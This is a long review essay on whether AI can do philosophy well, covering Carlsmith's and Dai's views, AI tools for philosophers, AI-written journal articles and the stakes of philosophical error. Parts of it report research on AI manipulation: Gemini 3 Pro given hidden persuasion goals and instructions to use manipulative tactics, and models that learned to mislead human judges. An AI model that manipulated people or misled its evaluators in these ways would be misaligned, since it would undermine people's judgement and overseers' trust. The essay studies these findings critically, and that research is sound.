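Carlsmith's main example of a philosophical error that people might never recover from concerns manipulation. He thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems systematically manipulated humanity. Such manipulation would also be hard to reverse, because it could damage the judgement people need to notice and correct an AI system's mistakes.

Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but other cases are less clear. Suppose a patient asks an AI system about a risky operation that could end her chronic pain. The system can reliably predict that she will accept if it describes the benefits first and refuse if it describes the risks first. Everything it would tell her is true and relevant. A human doctor also has to choose an order but usually can't foresee the effect, so few people would call that choice manipulative. The AI system can foresee the effect, so it determines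 her decision when it chooses the order.

The system could ask which order she prefers, but it may know how the wording will affect her answer. Carlsmith gives two other reasons why AI systems often won't be able to just ask. There may not be time, or the situation may be too complicated for any person to understand. He imagines a superintelligence deciding whether interacting with a million bots through some complex data structure counts as manipulative.

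Current definitions don't settle the patient's case. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) explains that persuasion can work through reasons a person can consciously evaluate, while manipulation often works covertly. The patient can evaluate every reason she hears, but she can't see how their order affects her. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening someone's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. Presenting the reasons in either order would exploit the same bias.

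The system could choose an order at random, the order that gives her the most accurate picture, or the order that leads to the decision she will be happiest with in ten years. Giving her the most accurate picture seems the easiest to defend, but then the system has to decide what an accurate picture is, such as whether the description should emphasise pain if she cares more about pain than about the risk of death.

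Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In some conversations it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and in others it had instructions not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

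In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. The two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy or got them to agree to sign a petition, so counting tactics is a poor way to measure a model's influence.

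It may also be a poor way to recognise manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. When the model was not instructed to manipulate, most of its replies contained none of the eight tactics, but it was still hiding its goal. It is already unclear whether that counts as manipulation, even in ordinary conversations that people can read in full.

Human examples may not be enough to teach the concept either. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so what sways people in one place may not sway people in another. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) warns that where people can't give a rule for telling unethical from ethical behaviour, we should expect models to fail too. This seems too pessimistic about ordinary cases, because people recognise rudeness without a rule and models can learn from their examples. But people can't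 label examples they don't understand, so a model would have to extend the concept from simpler ones.

### Where less philosophy is enough

Carlsmith thinks some parts of AI safety don't depend on sophisticated philosophy. People don't need a subtle theory to see that an AI system shouldn't kill everyone or escape its developer's control. In an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he wrote that such behaviour would flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions. But he accepts that bad philosophy could lead to it, for instance if a system reasoned its way out of a commitment to honesty.

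Carlsmith also rejects the idea that an AI system's concepts have to be perfect. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people couldn't even build a system that maximises the number of paperclips, because it would make strange borderline objects that it counted as paperclips but people didn't. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the pressure that a particular system puts on it. A system that avoids dishonest actions puts less pressure on its concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible. Near-perfect concepts might be necessary for an AI system that ruled the world without accepting correction, but he doesn't think people should try to build one.

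Many philosophical mistakes are also minor or reversible. For example, it matters little whether a hot dog counts as a sandwich. Carlsmith adds that borderline cases often matter less because they are borderline. Someone who values life needn't care much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive. But some borderline cases could matter a lot. Digital minds might be a borderline case of beings that can suffer, and a company could create billions of them.

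When a system is unsure, it can often ask people what to do, but first it has to notice that the case is unfamiliar. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut says researchers have studied this problem widely in settings such as image classification, but less in AI agents, which pose the greatest safety risks.

Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably depends on getting questions about consciousness and ethics right. But he thinks people only need to take the next few steps well, and don't need to know in advance how they will answer every question. He would leave some of the hardest questions until AI can help with them. Questions about manipulation are more urgent, because the AI systems providing that help might already be able to manipulate the people they work with.

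### Carlsmith's research list and Dai's doubts

Carlsmith thinks researchers can start now, mostly with methods that also suit other work that is hard to check. He suggests that they:

- collect excellent examples of human philosophy, especially of people extending a principle to a new case while deciding what to do, and train models on them
- train related skills, such as logic, legal analysis, forecasting and sensitivity to language
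- have the best human judges evaluate philosophical reasoning, including reasoning they couldn't have produced themselves
- use scalable oversight to go beyond what those judges can evaluate unaided
- let models reflect on their own values, and perhaps modify themselves in a contained setting, and study where they end up
- develop tools for seeing how a model reaches its conclusions
- use AI to help with all of this.

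Researchers could start with small experiments on reflection, giving copies of a model the same moral cases in different orders, letting each copy revise its principles and judgements, and seeing whether the copies reach the same equilibrium. If the order made a large difference, a developer would have to decide which result to trust. Asking people to do the same exercise would show whether order affects models more than it affects people.

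Dai doubts that methods like these can overcome the lack of fast feedback and of a trustworthy final standard. He thinks human evaluations would be unsafe if a superhuman system were optimising against them, and he finds the public results on scalable oversight underwhelming. The experiments so far partly support him. Ordinary models have learned to mislead human judges without anyone training them to. Debate substantially reduced a similar problem in mathematics, but nobody has shown that it would do the same in ethics.

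He also worries that AI might look philosophically competent without having learned all the important parts of human philosophy. Carlsmith's argument that AI will eventually be capable of good philosophy is true almost by definition, because it concerns systems better than people at everything. Real systems improve unevenly and might surpass people in most fields while remaining worse at philosophy. Carlsmith accepts that how soon AI gains this capability may matter, so the two disagree more about how dangerous the period before superintelligence will be than about what superintelligence could do.

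Dai at first thought that if AI pulled ahead in most fields but not in philosophy, it would be too late to stop. He later saw a slim chance of stopping if the AI systems themselves realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why that makes going ahead dangerous. He expects AI to lack this strategic competence by default too, but thinks that lack may be somewhat easier to fix than philosophical incompetence.

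Another reader thought that a world where Carlsmith's manipulation example was a real problem would be "absurdly dangerous", and asked whether he considered a pause ideal but impossible. In his previous essay, Carlsmith had written that it seems extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI systems with alien motives to turn down chances to take power. If people have to rely on them in this way, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

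## AI as an assistant to human philosophers

Philosophers can use AI without trusting its conclusions. A model can find literature, raise objections, test a definition or map an argument, and the philosopher then decides what to believe. A bad objection does little harm if the philosopher can tell that it is bad.

In *Ravens and robots* (2026), the decision theorist John Q describes using OpenAI's Deep Research on a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black is not a raven". A white shoe fits the second claim, so seeing one should apparently make you slightly more confident that all ravens are black. Most philosophers who have written about the puzzle accept this. John Q imagined a world with one raven and one shoe whose colours are unrelated, where you learn nothing about the raven by looking at the shoe.

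Deep Research pointed him to a more complicated 1960s version of his argument and to other work he didn't know. It also gave arguments for the majority view that were good enough to make him refine his own. These references and objections were useful, but the model eventually agreed with him, as he says language models usually do, so its agreement is not much evidence that he is right.

Clay and Ontiveros's *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* describes more ambitious tools. Some would summarise a field, answer questions as a Platonist might, or translate arguments into formal logic. Another would store thousands of philosophical claims and work out the logical relations between them. It might contain the claims that a physical duplicate of you could lack consciousness and that, if this is possible, a certain theory of mind is false. A philosopher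 who accepted both claims and the theory would learn that they can't all be true. Philosophers could submit sets of claims to a shared system, much as they now submit papers to journals, and other philosophers would check them.

### An argument that philosophers should use AI

Clay and Ontiveros think such tools could change philosophy as much as writing did. They argue that philosophers have an obligation to help create them:

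1. Philosophers with good AI tools would be much better at finding alternatives to their views, finding literature, detecting errors, having new ideas, asking worthwhile questions and justifying their claims.
2. If so, they would be much more likely to reach more philosophical truths, or to get further towards them.
3. Philosophy progresses when philosophers reach more truths or get further towards them.
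4. AI will probably be good enough to help significantly within ten years.
5. The tools will probably be much less useful unless philosophers help to develop them and theorise about them.
6. Insofar as philosophers should be doing philosophy at all, they should put effort into increasing its progress, in proportion to how much a given method lets them increase it.

They conclude that philosophers should put significant effort into developing these tools now and use them as soon as they exist. This obligation doesn't apply to a philosopher with a more urgent duty, such as taking a partner to hospital, and if enough philosophers work on AI tools, the rest can study something else.

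The 2023 article's forecast about AI has already come true for tools that find literature and raise objections. The claim that philosophers must help develop the tools is less certain, since John Q got useful help from a general-purpose product. But Clay and Ontiveros are right that someone with philosophical skill has to check whether one claim supports another.

Some philosophers would reject the definition of progress as accumulating true claims. Weinberg (2026) reported in *New* that a new Oxford series on the philosophy of AI, edited by Lazar, treats progress as more than that. If progress also requires understanding, a philosopher who accepts a true conclusion because a model recommended it may not have made any. Clay and Ontiveros say that AI would help with other kinds of progress too, but they argue in detail only that it would help philosophers accumulate true claims.

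Others reject the moral premise. The psychologist Bloom, in *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, describes philosophers who see their subject as a conversation or a game. One said that using AI would be like looking up the answer to the day's Wordle. Bloom replies that nobody would respect a cancer researcher who did worse work because it was more fun. His reply is convincing when other people rely on the answer, as when a philosopher advises a hospital on who should get a transplant, but less so for a puzzle that matters only to the people who enjoy it.

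The weakest step, though, is the inference that philosophers who are better at these tasks will reach more truths. Clay and Ontiveros defend it by saying that an error is, in large part, something that leads to false conclusions. A philosopher who finds more errors should therefore end up with fewer false beliefs. This is hard to deny, but it requires premise 1 to be about finding real errors, and they support that mostly by describing what the tools would do. If the tools only help philosophers produce more objections and more polished arguments, premise 2 is doubtful.

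Suppose a utilitarian and a Kantian are writing about whether it can be right to kill one person to save five. Each uses a model to find objections and answer them. Both papers improve, but neither philosopher changes their mind, so at least one of them is still wrong. Clay and Ontiveros would count the better arguments as partial progress, but those arguments are progress towards the truth only if they eventually help people find it.

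Clay and Ontiveros also expect AI to help philosophers understand one another's arguments and reach agreement for the right reasons, which they treat as a sign of truth. But if everyone uses the same model, they may agree because they have all picked up its mistakes.

### What philosophers wanted in 2024

Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 philosophers at 14 American universities for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024). Those who had hardly used language models tried GPT-4 during the interview. Some interviewees thought models were useful for teaching undergraduates or getting to know a topic, but none thought models could reliably help with serious philosophical thinking.

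The philosophers said their ideas usually came from puzzles they noticed while reading or talking to people. They wanted conversation partners who would listen charitably but also push an idea further and take intellectual risks. The models of the time tried to see all sides and avoided taking a position. One philosopher called them "cowardly". It was easy to talk them into contradicting themselves, and they had no memory of earlier conversations. They also answered questions without asking any, so talking to one was like conducting an interview.

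Ye and colleagues summarise these complaints as a lack of selfhood and a lack of initiative. By selfhood they mean having lasting views and using them consistently, and by initiative they mean pursuing goals that the user didn't set. They propose three roles for better models. Suppose a philosopher is writing a defence of eating meat. A "Respondent" would have firm views, perhaps those of a committed vegetarian, and react to each draft. A "Monitor" would have initiative but no fixed view, and might interrupt to ask why she discusses animals' pain and not their deaths. An "Interlocutor" would have both views and initiative, and might say that her paper's most interesting question is one she has barely mentioned.

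Some of these complaints are now out of date. Deep Research argued with John Q at length before giving in. AI agents also show more initiative. In *A Request from an AI*, Weinberg (2026), who edits the philosophy blog Daily Nous, describes an email from an agent calling itself Clips. Clips had written an essay for a contest meant to measure AI's philosophical ability, but was having trouble with the rule that every entry needs a human custodian. Trying to enter a contest still falls short of the curiosity about a problem that the philosophers had in mind.

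### The Counterexample Game

Philosophy students sometimes play a game in which one person defines a concept, another looks for a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it with 20 concepts, including friend, weed, expert and lying. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each. One copy of a model then gave a counterexample, another copy revised the definition, and they repeated the process.

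The initial definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". A model offered the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. Poker is still a game, so the definition was too narrow. All five human judges and the AI judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, accepted the counterexample.

A model then repaired the definition. The next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which suggests that the new definition required rules. Four of the five people rejected the counterexample because they didn't think such play was a game. Opus accepted it, and argued that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all call such play a game.

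Accepting a doubtful counterexample can make the next definition worse. If a model drops the requirement for rules so that its definition covers make-believe, the definition may also cover daydreaming. The model then has to add a clause to exclude daydreaming, and someone can object to that clause too.

The five human judges were Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy. They rated 60 counterexamples from early rounds of the game and accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. The human judges disagreed with Opus in 108 of 300 comparisons, and in 96 of those the human rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted.

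However, pairs of human judges also agreed on only 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, and Opus agreed with individual judges on 57% to 72%. Opus therefore seems to have had a reasonable sense of which counterexamples were better, but to have been too willing to accept them.

Drucker and Mahowald ran the game in two setups, with six separate games per concept in each. In the first, Opus played both roles for 10 rounds. In the second, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. The two setups produced 7,200 rounds in all. The table shows the results of the 50-round games, with Opus as the judge.

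| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Valid counterexamples | 48% | 9% |

The definitions became slightly more accurate in the first two rounds and then stopped improving. They turned into lists of special cases. Letting the models see the earlier rounds didn't help.

Valid counterexamples should become rarer as a definition improves, but these definitions had stopped improving. By the end, at least nine in ten repairs answered objections that even a lenient judge rejected. The game did not allow the models to leave a definition unchanged.

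Human philosophers sometimes do better by starting a definition again than by repairing it. In 1978 Bernard Suits defined playing a game as, roughly, voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. His definition covers the unhappy poker player without a special clause. Other philosophers, following Wittgenstein, think that no single feature is common to all games. If they are right, no amount of repair would produce a perfect definition.

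The study has some important limits. Only Opus rated the accuracy of the definitions, on a five-point scale that could miss small improvements. No people played the game under the same rules, so we don't know whether they would also have run out of good counterexamples. The models are also older than the best ones available in late 2026.

The results are more encouraging for assisting philosophers than for automating their work. A philosopher who reads three early counterexamples can expect to find about one that these judges would accept, which is probably worth a few minutes. She can ignore the others and stop when the suggestions get worse, which nobody did in the experiment.

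### AI in published philosophy

AI-written text is now common in philosophy journals. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran a detector on 11,954 papers published between 2021 and 2026. The share of text it flagged rose after 2022 and reached about 12% in 2026. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the detector and the threshold for flagging. A detector also can't find AI help that leaves no trace in the wording. For example, it would have found nothing if John Q had written up his discussion with Deep Research entirely in his own words.

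The best-known case is an article written mostly by Claude, which *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published in August 2026. The article names Goldstein as its only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgements. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, developed some arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, quotes him as saying that his goal is to discover new and important truths, and that using AI well leads to more of them.

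Later that month the journal banned AI-authored content. According to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, the new policy says that journals both spread knowledge and identify talented researchers. There are many other ways to spread knowledge but few to identify talent. This would be a reason to reject even an excellent AI-written article, so the ban is little evidence of the quality of Goldstein's.

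Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) explains a different reason that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has for wanting journals to reject AI-written papers. Readers can't fully assess every argument they see, so they need some way to decide which ones deserve their time. An expert's paper is some evidence that its view is worth thinking about. An AI-written paper is weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible paper for almost any view.

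Others would allow AI to do whatever a human helper may do. *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (Weinberg, 2026) discusses this principle, which comes from the philosopher Kyle van Oosterum. It lets a writer ask a model for objections or a final fact-check, but not take credit for an article that the model wrote. Goldstein's article is a hard case because he acknowledged Claude's work, but a person who had written most of an article would normally be one of its authors.

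The journal *Ethics* requires authors to disclose AI-generated content and explain how they used the tools, according to a reader's comment on Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. But Loi (2025) points out in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* that authors who admit to substantial AI help may damage their reputations, which gives those who relied on it most the strongest reason not to disclose it. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that editors of several leading journals will meet in New York in April 2027 to discuss a common response.

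### Better papers or better judgement

Bloom suggests testing whether AI improves a paper by asking experts to compare versions written with and without it, without telling them which is which. This would measure the paper's quality but not its author's judgement. The author might have changed her mind after reading a model's objections, or pasted in replies she doesn't understand.

Weinberg (2026), in *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use*, reports that the philosophy department at Trinity College in Connecticut voted unanimously to forbid any use of AI in its courses, including for summarising readings or finding ideas. According to the policy, AI undermines the abilities philosophy is supposed to develop, such as reading and reasoning. Several of the philosophers whom Ye and colleagues interviewed similarly thought that nobody could simply speed up the parts of philosophy that matter.

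None of this measures the effect on people's judgement. A little evidence comes from the COVID-19 study, where debates made people more accurate but a single adviser didn't. A philosopher who asks a model only to strengthen her paper is more like someone with a single adviser. John Q had worked out his own argument before he consulted the model, and the model then argued against him, which probably made the exchange more useful.

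Researchers could test this with graduate students. The students would rate 50 of the critiques in LMCA, spend a term writing papers with or without a model's help, and then rate 50 more critiques on their own. Experts who didn't know which students had used AI would grade the papers. If the students with AI wrote better papers but became worse at rating critiques, AI would have improved their output while weakening their judgement. A third group could use models only to get objections, to see whether that avoids the problem.

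### When the tools are better than their users

Clay and Ontiveros compare their tools to chess programs that suggest moves for a person to choose between. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move. Players know this because they can see who wins. A philosopher who overrules a model gets no such result, so she may not find out when its judgement has become better than hers.

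A philosopher could also defer to an AI too early. Someone who accepted every counterexample that Opus accepted would often have repaired definitions that most of the human judges saw no problem with. Having the final say is most valuable when the person can recognise work better than her own, and it is uncertain how far people can do this in philosophy.

In their 2023 article, Clay and Ontiveros set aside AI that does substantial philosophy itself. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, says they thought it was further off. They are now building such a system, Pensatura, and have a working prototype. It looks up sources, develops arguments, examines objections and puts together an answer. Clay wants it to inform decisions such as how much authority an AI company should give a research system that helped design its own safety tests. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI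 for Philosophy*, also expects AI to drive a significant share of philosophical research, and welcomes this.

Pensatura stores each argument's premises together with a claim about how they support the conclusion, and people or later inquiries can challenge either. It uses Lean to check arguments it has formalized. This should make individual mistakes easier to find, although Lean can't check whether a premise is true.

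The amount of material is a bigger obstacle. Clay says the project already uses about 2 billion tokens a day, or perhaps 1.5 billion words. It would take about 12,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, to read it all. Nobody needs to read every discarded draft, but someone has to decide which parts to read, and AI will likely do that too.

Weinberg, who published Clay's essay, is ambivalent about the project. He doubts that philosophy is mainly about getting answers and worries about what such a system might replace. Clay is asking philosophers to help work out what would count as success. They would also need to work out when people should accept answers they would have rejected on their own.

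## How costly philosophical errors could be, and whether capable AI avoids them by default

If people accept answers from AI that they can't check, some of those answers will be wrong. Researchers disagree about how much these errors would matter, and about whether AI systems that are capable in other ways will reason well about philosophy without special effort from their developers. Anyone who expects the errors to be minor, or expects capable AI to avoid them, has little reason to prioritize this work.

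### Why Dai expects the errors to be costly

Dai (2019) argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and that every way of doing so could easily fail. Three of the ways he lists are the AI designs he described in 2013, in which the builders give the system the answers, give it a method for finding them, or have it learn from human philosophers.

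Other people had since suggested two more plans. In the first, humanity would stop technological progress after developing AI but before settling space, and spend thousands or even millions of years thinking. This would need worldwide cooperation. In the second, AI systems would stay under their users' control. Some users would care about philosophy, and their systems would keep them safe and get them a fair share of the universe's resources until they found the answers. Those users would have to keep their good judgement while living among very powerful AI systems.

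Dai described the dangers more concretely when a reader of his essay *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) asked what would go wrong. He expects technology to keep advancing faster than philosophy, leaving people without the wisdom to handle it. He thinks AI is already an example, because some people want to build it without regard to safety, believing it will automatically share their values. If technology ever lets people make their values permanent, he thinks many might do so to show loyalty to a religion or ideology.

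He also expects developers to optimise AI systems for persuasion, and thinks people won't know how to resist bad philosophical arguments that sound good. A fact-checker wouldn't be enough, because every factual statement in a bad argument might be true. Someone could argue, for example, that digital minds don't matter because they are made of silicon. To warn people, a system would have to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, says this kind of defence may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take decades.

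### Errors that people can and can't undo

In the same exchange, Dai said that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. They can also recover from some philosophical errors. Suppose an AI adviser persuades a government that the interests of people born after 2100 count for almost nothing, and the government cancels its plans for sea defences. Thirty years later, voters decide that the argument was bad and elect a government that builds them. The delay may have cost a lot of money and led to some deaths, but people could still see the mistake and change the policy.

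An error is irrecoverable if nobody is left who can both recognise and correct it, or if it destroys something irreplaceable. Suppose the government had also declared its official morality final, and had trained the AI systems that run its courts, schools and army to uphold it and to train their successors to do the same. If that morality gave no weight to digital minds, the systems could go on creating and mistreating such minds for millions of years. Critics might see the mistake but couldn't correct it, and after a few generations in those schools there might be nobody left who saw it.

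Persuasion could have the same result without an army, as in Carlsmith's example of large-scale manipulation.

Recoverable errors can still be terrible. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and abolition did nothing for the slaves who had already died.

### Reasons to expect a modest cost

Christiano gave a much lower estimate in a comment on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), a post about AI systems that learn what people want by observing them. He tentatively thought the total loss from philosophical error was "modest over the next subjective century". A subjective century presumably means as much thinking and experience as would normally fit into a hundred years, which could pass in a few calendar years if AI systems think much faster than people.

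Christiano disputed the argument that humanity must answer a wide range of philosophical questions before building AI because building it would lock in the answers. He accepted that a lack of philosophical understanding would do some harm, for example when people have to decide how much extra risk of extinction to accept for faster progress. He added that he might become more enthusiastic about metaphilosophy if he changed his mind about the size of that harm.

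Christiano could agree with Dai that locking in a serious mistake would be a disaster. They disagree more about how soon people will have to make irreversible choices. If AI systems remain open to correction, a century of philosophical mistakes may do limited damage. But a single government that locked in its values during that century could do permanent harm, and Christiano doesn't argue in his short comment that this is unlikely.

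In response to *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, William_S suggested that a pretty good future might require far less philosophy than the best possible one. Another reader, Shmi, suggested by analogy with physics that people might make AI safe enough without resolving every philosophical difficulty. Soviet physicists rejected a whole approach to quantum theory for years because of a mathematical inconsistency, while others kept working on it and produced an extraordinarily precise theory of light and electrons without ever removing the inconsistency.

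Dai accepted that there is a significant chance of getting lucky this way, but didn't think anyone trying to minimise the risk of catastrophe should rely on it. A weakness of the comparison is that physicists knew the theory was good because its predictions matched their measurements.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who also took part in the discussion, thought history gave some grounds for optimism, because over the past few centuries philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than new technology has created situations that people's values couldn't handle. But he called this a weak argument, because if something had corrupted our ancestors' values, we would have inherited the corrupted values and approve of the result.

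Shah was also less worried than Dai about AI systems corrupting people's values by accident. He expected the people overseeing AI to know about this danger and tell their systems to be careful. Dai replied that someone can want to be careful without knowing how. For example, a cautious system might keep asking its overseer what to do in unfamiliar situations, and the questions could distort the overseer's values. Shah agreed this was a problem but thought people would face it even without AI, since they could think of the same questions themselves.

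### How much there is to lose

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that humanity could miss nearly all the value of the future by getting one question in population ethics wrong. According to totalism, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's well-being. According to critical-level theories, an extra life makes the world better only if the person's well-being is above some level *c*. If *N* people each have well-being *w*, both views fit the formula

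value = *N* × (*w* − *c*)

where *c* is 0 for a totalist.

Suppose resources could support either 1,000 billion people with a well-being of 1 each or one billion with 10 each. For a totalist, the large population is worth 1,000 billion and the small one 10 billion, so choosing the small one loses 99% of the value. If the critical level *c* is 5, the small population is worth 5 billion and the large one −4,000 billion, which is worse than having no people at all. Whichever theory is right, acting on the other would be a huge mistake.

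In his essay, Matthew Adelstein guesses that a future shaped by a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best future, if one theory is correct. He guesses that a future not guided by any moral theory would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. On these figures, the unguided future would have less than 1% of the value of the best one.

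The calculations assume that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of people. If a few billion people living happily for a very long time is nearly as good as a future can get, far less is at stake. William_S seems to have had something like this view in mind when he imagined a pretty good future. How bad a philosophical error would be is therefore partly a philosophical question that technological forecasts can't settle.

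Some possible errors would be catastrophic on almost any moral view, though, not just totalism. Adelstein expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital, and he thinks people could easily ignore the suffering of at least some of them, as they have often ignored the suffering of those different from themselves.

Adelstein concludes that people should eventually give most important decisions to AI systems that reflect carefully on morality, because people left to themselves would probably get moral questions wrong. Dai also thinks the stakes are very high, but fears that AI will make things worse. Which of them is right depends largely on how good AI becomes at philosophy.

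### Why philosophical skill might come by default

Adelstein's main argument compares AI training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured general intelligence, along with many intuitions that helped people survive and reproduce. Philosophical ability was a by-product, since giving the right answer to Newcomb's problem didn't help our ancestors have more children. Training AI for general intelligence might also produce philosophical ability. Adelstein expects AI to eventually do better than humans at philosophy, because developers want it to think clearly about important subjects, whereas evolution didn't select for philosophical ability.

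The argument requires people to have some philosophical knowledge already. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example that philosophers now know average utilitarianism is false. Under this theory, the best population is the one with the highest average well-being, so adding a person who will live in agony improves the world if everyone else is in even worse agony. Most people can see that something is wrong with that, although no experiment could show it. But Dai worries about questions on which philosophers still disagree, and success with easier questions is only modest evidence that the same ability will be enough for these.

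Dai accepts that AI could develop philosophical ability the way people did. But nobody understands why people have it, so nobody can say whether training a language model will reproduce the cause. He thinks it would be risky to rely on AI developing the ability this way.

Shah expected AI to keep up in philosophy for a different reason. He reasoned that people are only just capable of philosophy and other animals can't do it at all, so there may be a lot of room for improvement. He also suggested that philosophy might be easier to automate than science, because much philosophical writing is freely available online, while many scientific questions require slow experiments that produce little data. He called his intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

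Dai replied that AI can learn from scientific papers too, and guessed that there are at least ten times as many of those as philosophy papers. He added that even a few experiments keep science from going badly wrong, so developers can push AI much harder in science without leading it to false conclusions.

Adelstein, like Dai, notes that philosophers don't have to wait for experiments, so huge numbers of capable AI systems could do philosophy as fast as they can think. This is a good reason to expect fast work, but he acknowledges that it doesn't show the work will be good. A system that could do a century of philosophy in a week could spend that week building on a mistake, with no failed experiment to expose it.

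### Why it might not

In his essay on hands, Dai compares philosophy with a weakness of early image generators. In 2024 they could produce beautiful landscapes but often drew people with four or six fingers. Hands take many positions and are often partly hidden, and most hands in the training images were small and blurred. Good philosophy is similarly rare in the text that language models learn from, and much of what people call philosophy is unhelpful.

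Dai expected developers to eventually fix the hands in AI-generated images, because anyone can see when a generated hand has six fingers, photographers can take more pictures of hands, and people understand how hands work. Philosophy has none of these advantages. He later added that image generators had become much better at hands, though leading models still couldn't count fingers reliably. When he showed four of them a picture with eight fingers, three answered ten and one answered twelve.

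In a comment on Armstrong's post, Dai predicted that AI would help first with the activities people understand best in mathematical or computational terms, such as chess and finding proofs, and that moral philosophy would be among the last. AI's success in mathematics fits this prediction. But language models also write fluent essays and hold conversations, and nobody has a good mathematical account of how people do either. This means lack of understanding is less of an obstacle than Dai thought, and lack of feedback seems to explain the remaining weaknesses better.

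Commercial incentives could add to the problem. Companies that sell AI systems have customers for working software and new drugs, but few for a better theory of consciousness. Dai argued that developers might therefore neglect philosophical ability in favor of technical ability, making AI's abilities more uneven than people's. Shah replied that society already spends far more on technology than on philosophy, so this would continue an existing imbalance. He also expected AI systems to have roughly the same mix of abilities as people, because developers were training them in a way that resembled human development. Christiano, too, thought Dai overestimated how unevenly AI would speed up different kinds of work, though he didn't hold this view firmly.

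Adelstein himself gives another reason for doubt, which is that careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent. Suppose a model starts out believing that only beings who can make promises deserve moral concern, and also that babies deserve it. Intelligence helps the model find the contradiction but doesn't determine which belief it gives up. If it is surer of the principle, it will give up its concern for babies, and the smarter it is, the better it will be at answering objections.

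He also considers whether a system would have to be conscious to understand some questions, such as why pain is bad. He thinks models will pick up many human intuitions from human writing, and that people could create conscious AI if necessary. But to do this on purpose, people would have to know which systems are conscious, which is one of the questions they would want AI's help with.

### What the probabilities refer to

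Several people have put numbers on their expectations. The numbers are about quite different things.

| Estimate | Source | What it is a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% | Adelstein | The world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions |
| 30–40% | A commenter in an online discussion | Superintelligent AI will not cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy, given that developers achieve intent alignment but make no special effort on philosophy |
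| 27% | Forecasters on the website Metaculus, as the same commenter reported | AI philosophical competence will be "solved" five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence |

Adelstein's 60% is not a forecast of what will happen by default. He doesn't say when people might build such systems, and building them might take a lot of deliberate work. He is undecided about whether superintelligence would come with philosophical skill, and gives no number. He does think AI will probably get closer to the right moral answers than people do, even if it doesn't reach them.

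The commenter's estimate is about default competence, but with a lower standard for success, because an AI system could avoid causing a catastrophe by leaving hard questions open, without discovering the right answers. Even so, the estimate, taken literally, implies a 60–70% chance that a superintelligence with good intentions would cause a catastrophe unless its developers worked hard to prevent it. The commenter based it mainly on Dai's arguments, and also on the results for OpenAI's o1, which had improved much more in subjects with clear right answers than in writing. The commenter also warned against taking the Metaculus forecast very seriously, because the question is so unlike those that forecasters usually answer.

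None of these numbers comes from a model or a record of similar cases, so they are mainly evidence of what people believe. They suggest that even people who have thought about default competence and are sympathetic to the idea are far from sure of it.

The commenter was replying to someone who distinguished two kinds of hard questions, and this distinction may explain some of the disagreement. Some questions have factual answers that nobody can check yet, such as whether people would be horrified by an AI system's plan if they fully understood it. Developers can train AI to answer these using similar questions whose answers they know but hide from the model. The same skill is useful for many ordinary tasks, so AI will probably have a good deal of it before it becomes strongly superintelligent. Other questions, such as what makes anything right or wrong, may have no factual answer to check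 even in principle, and the same person was still quite worried that AI wouldn't become good at those by default.

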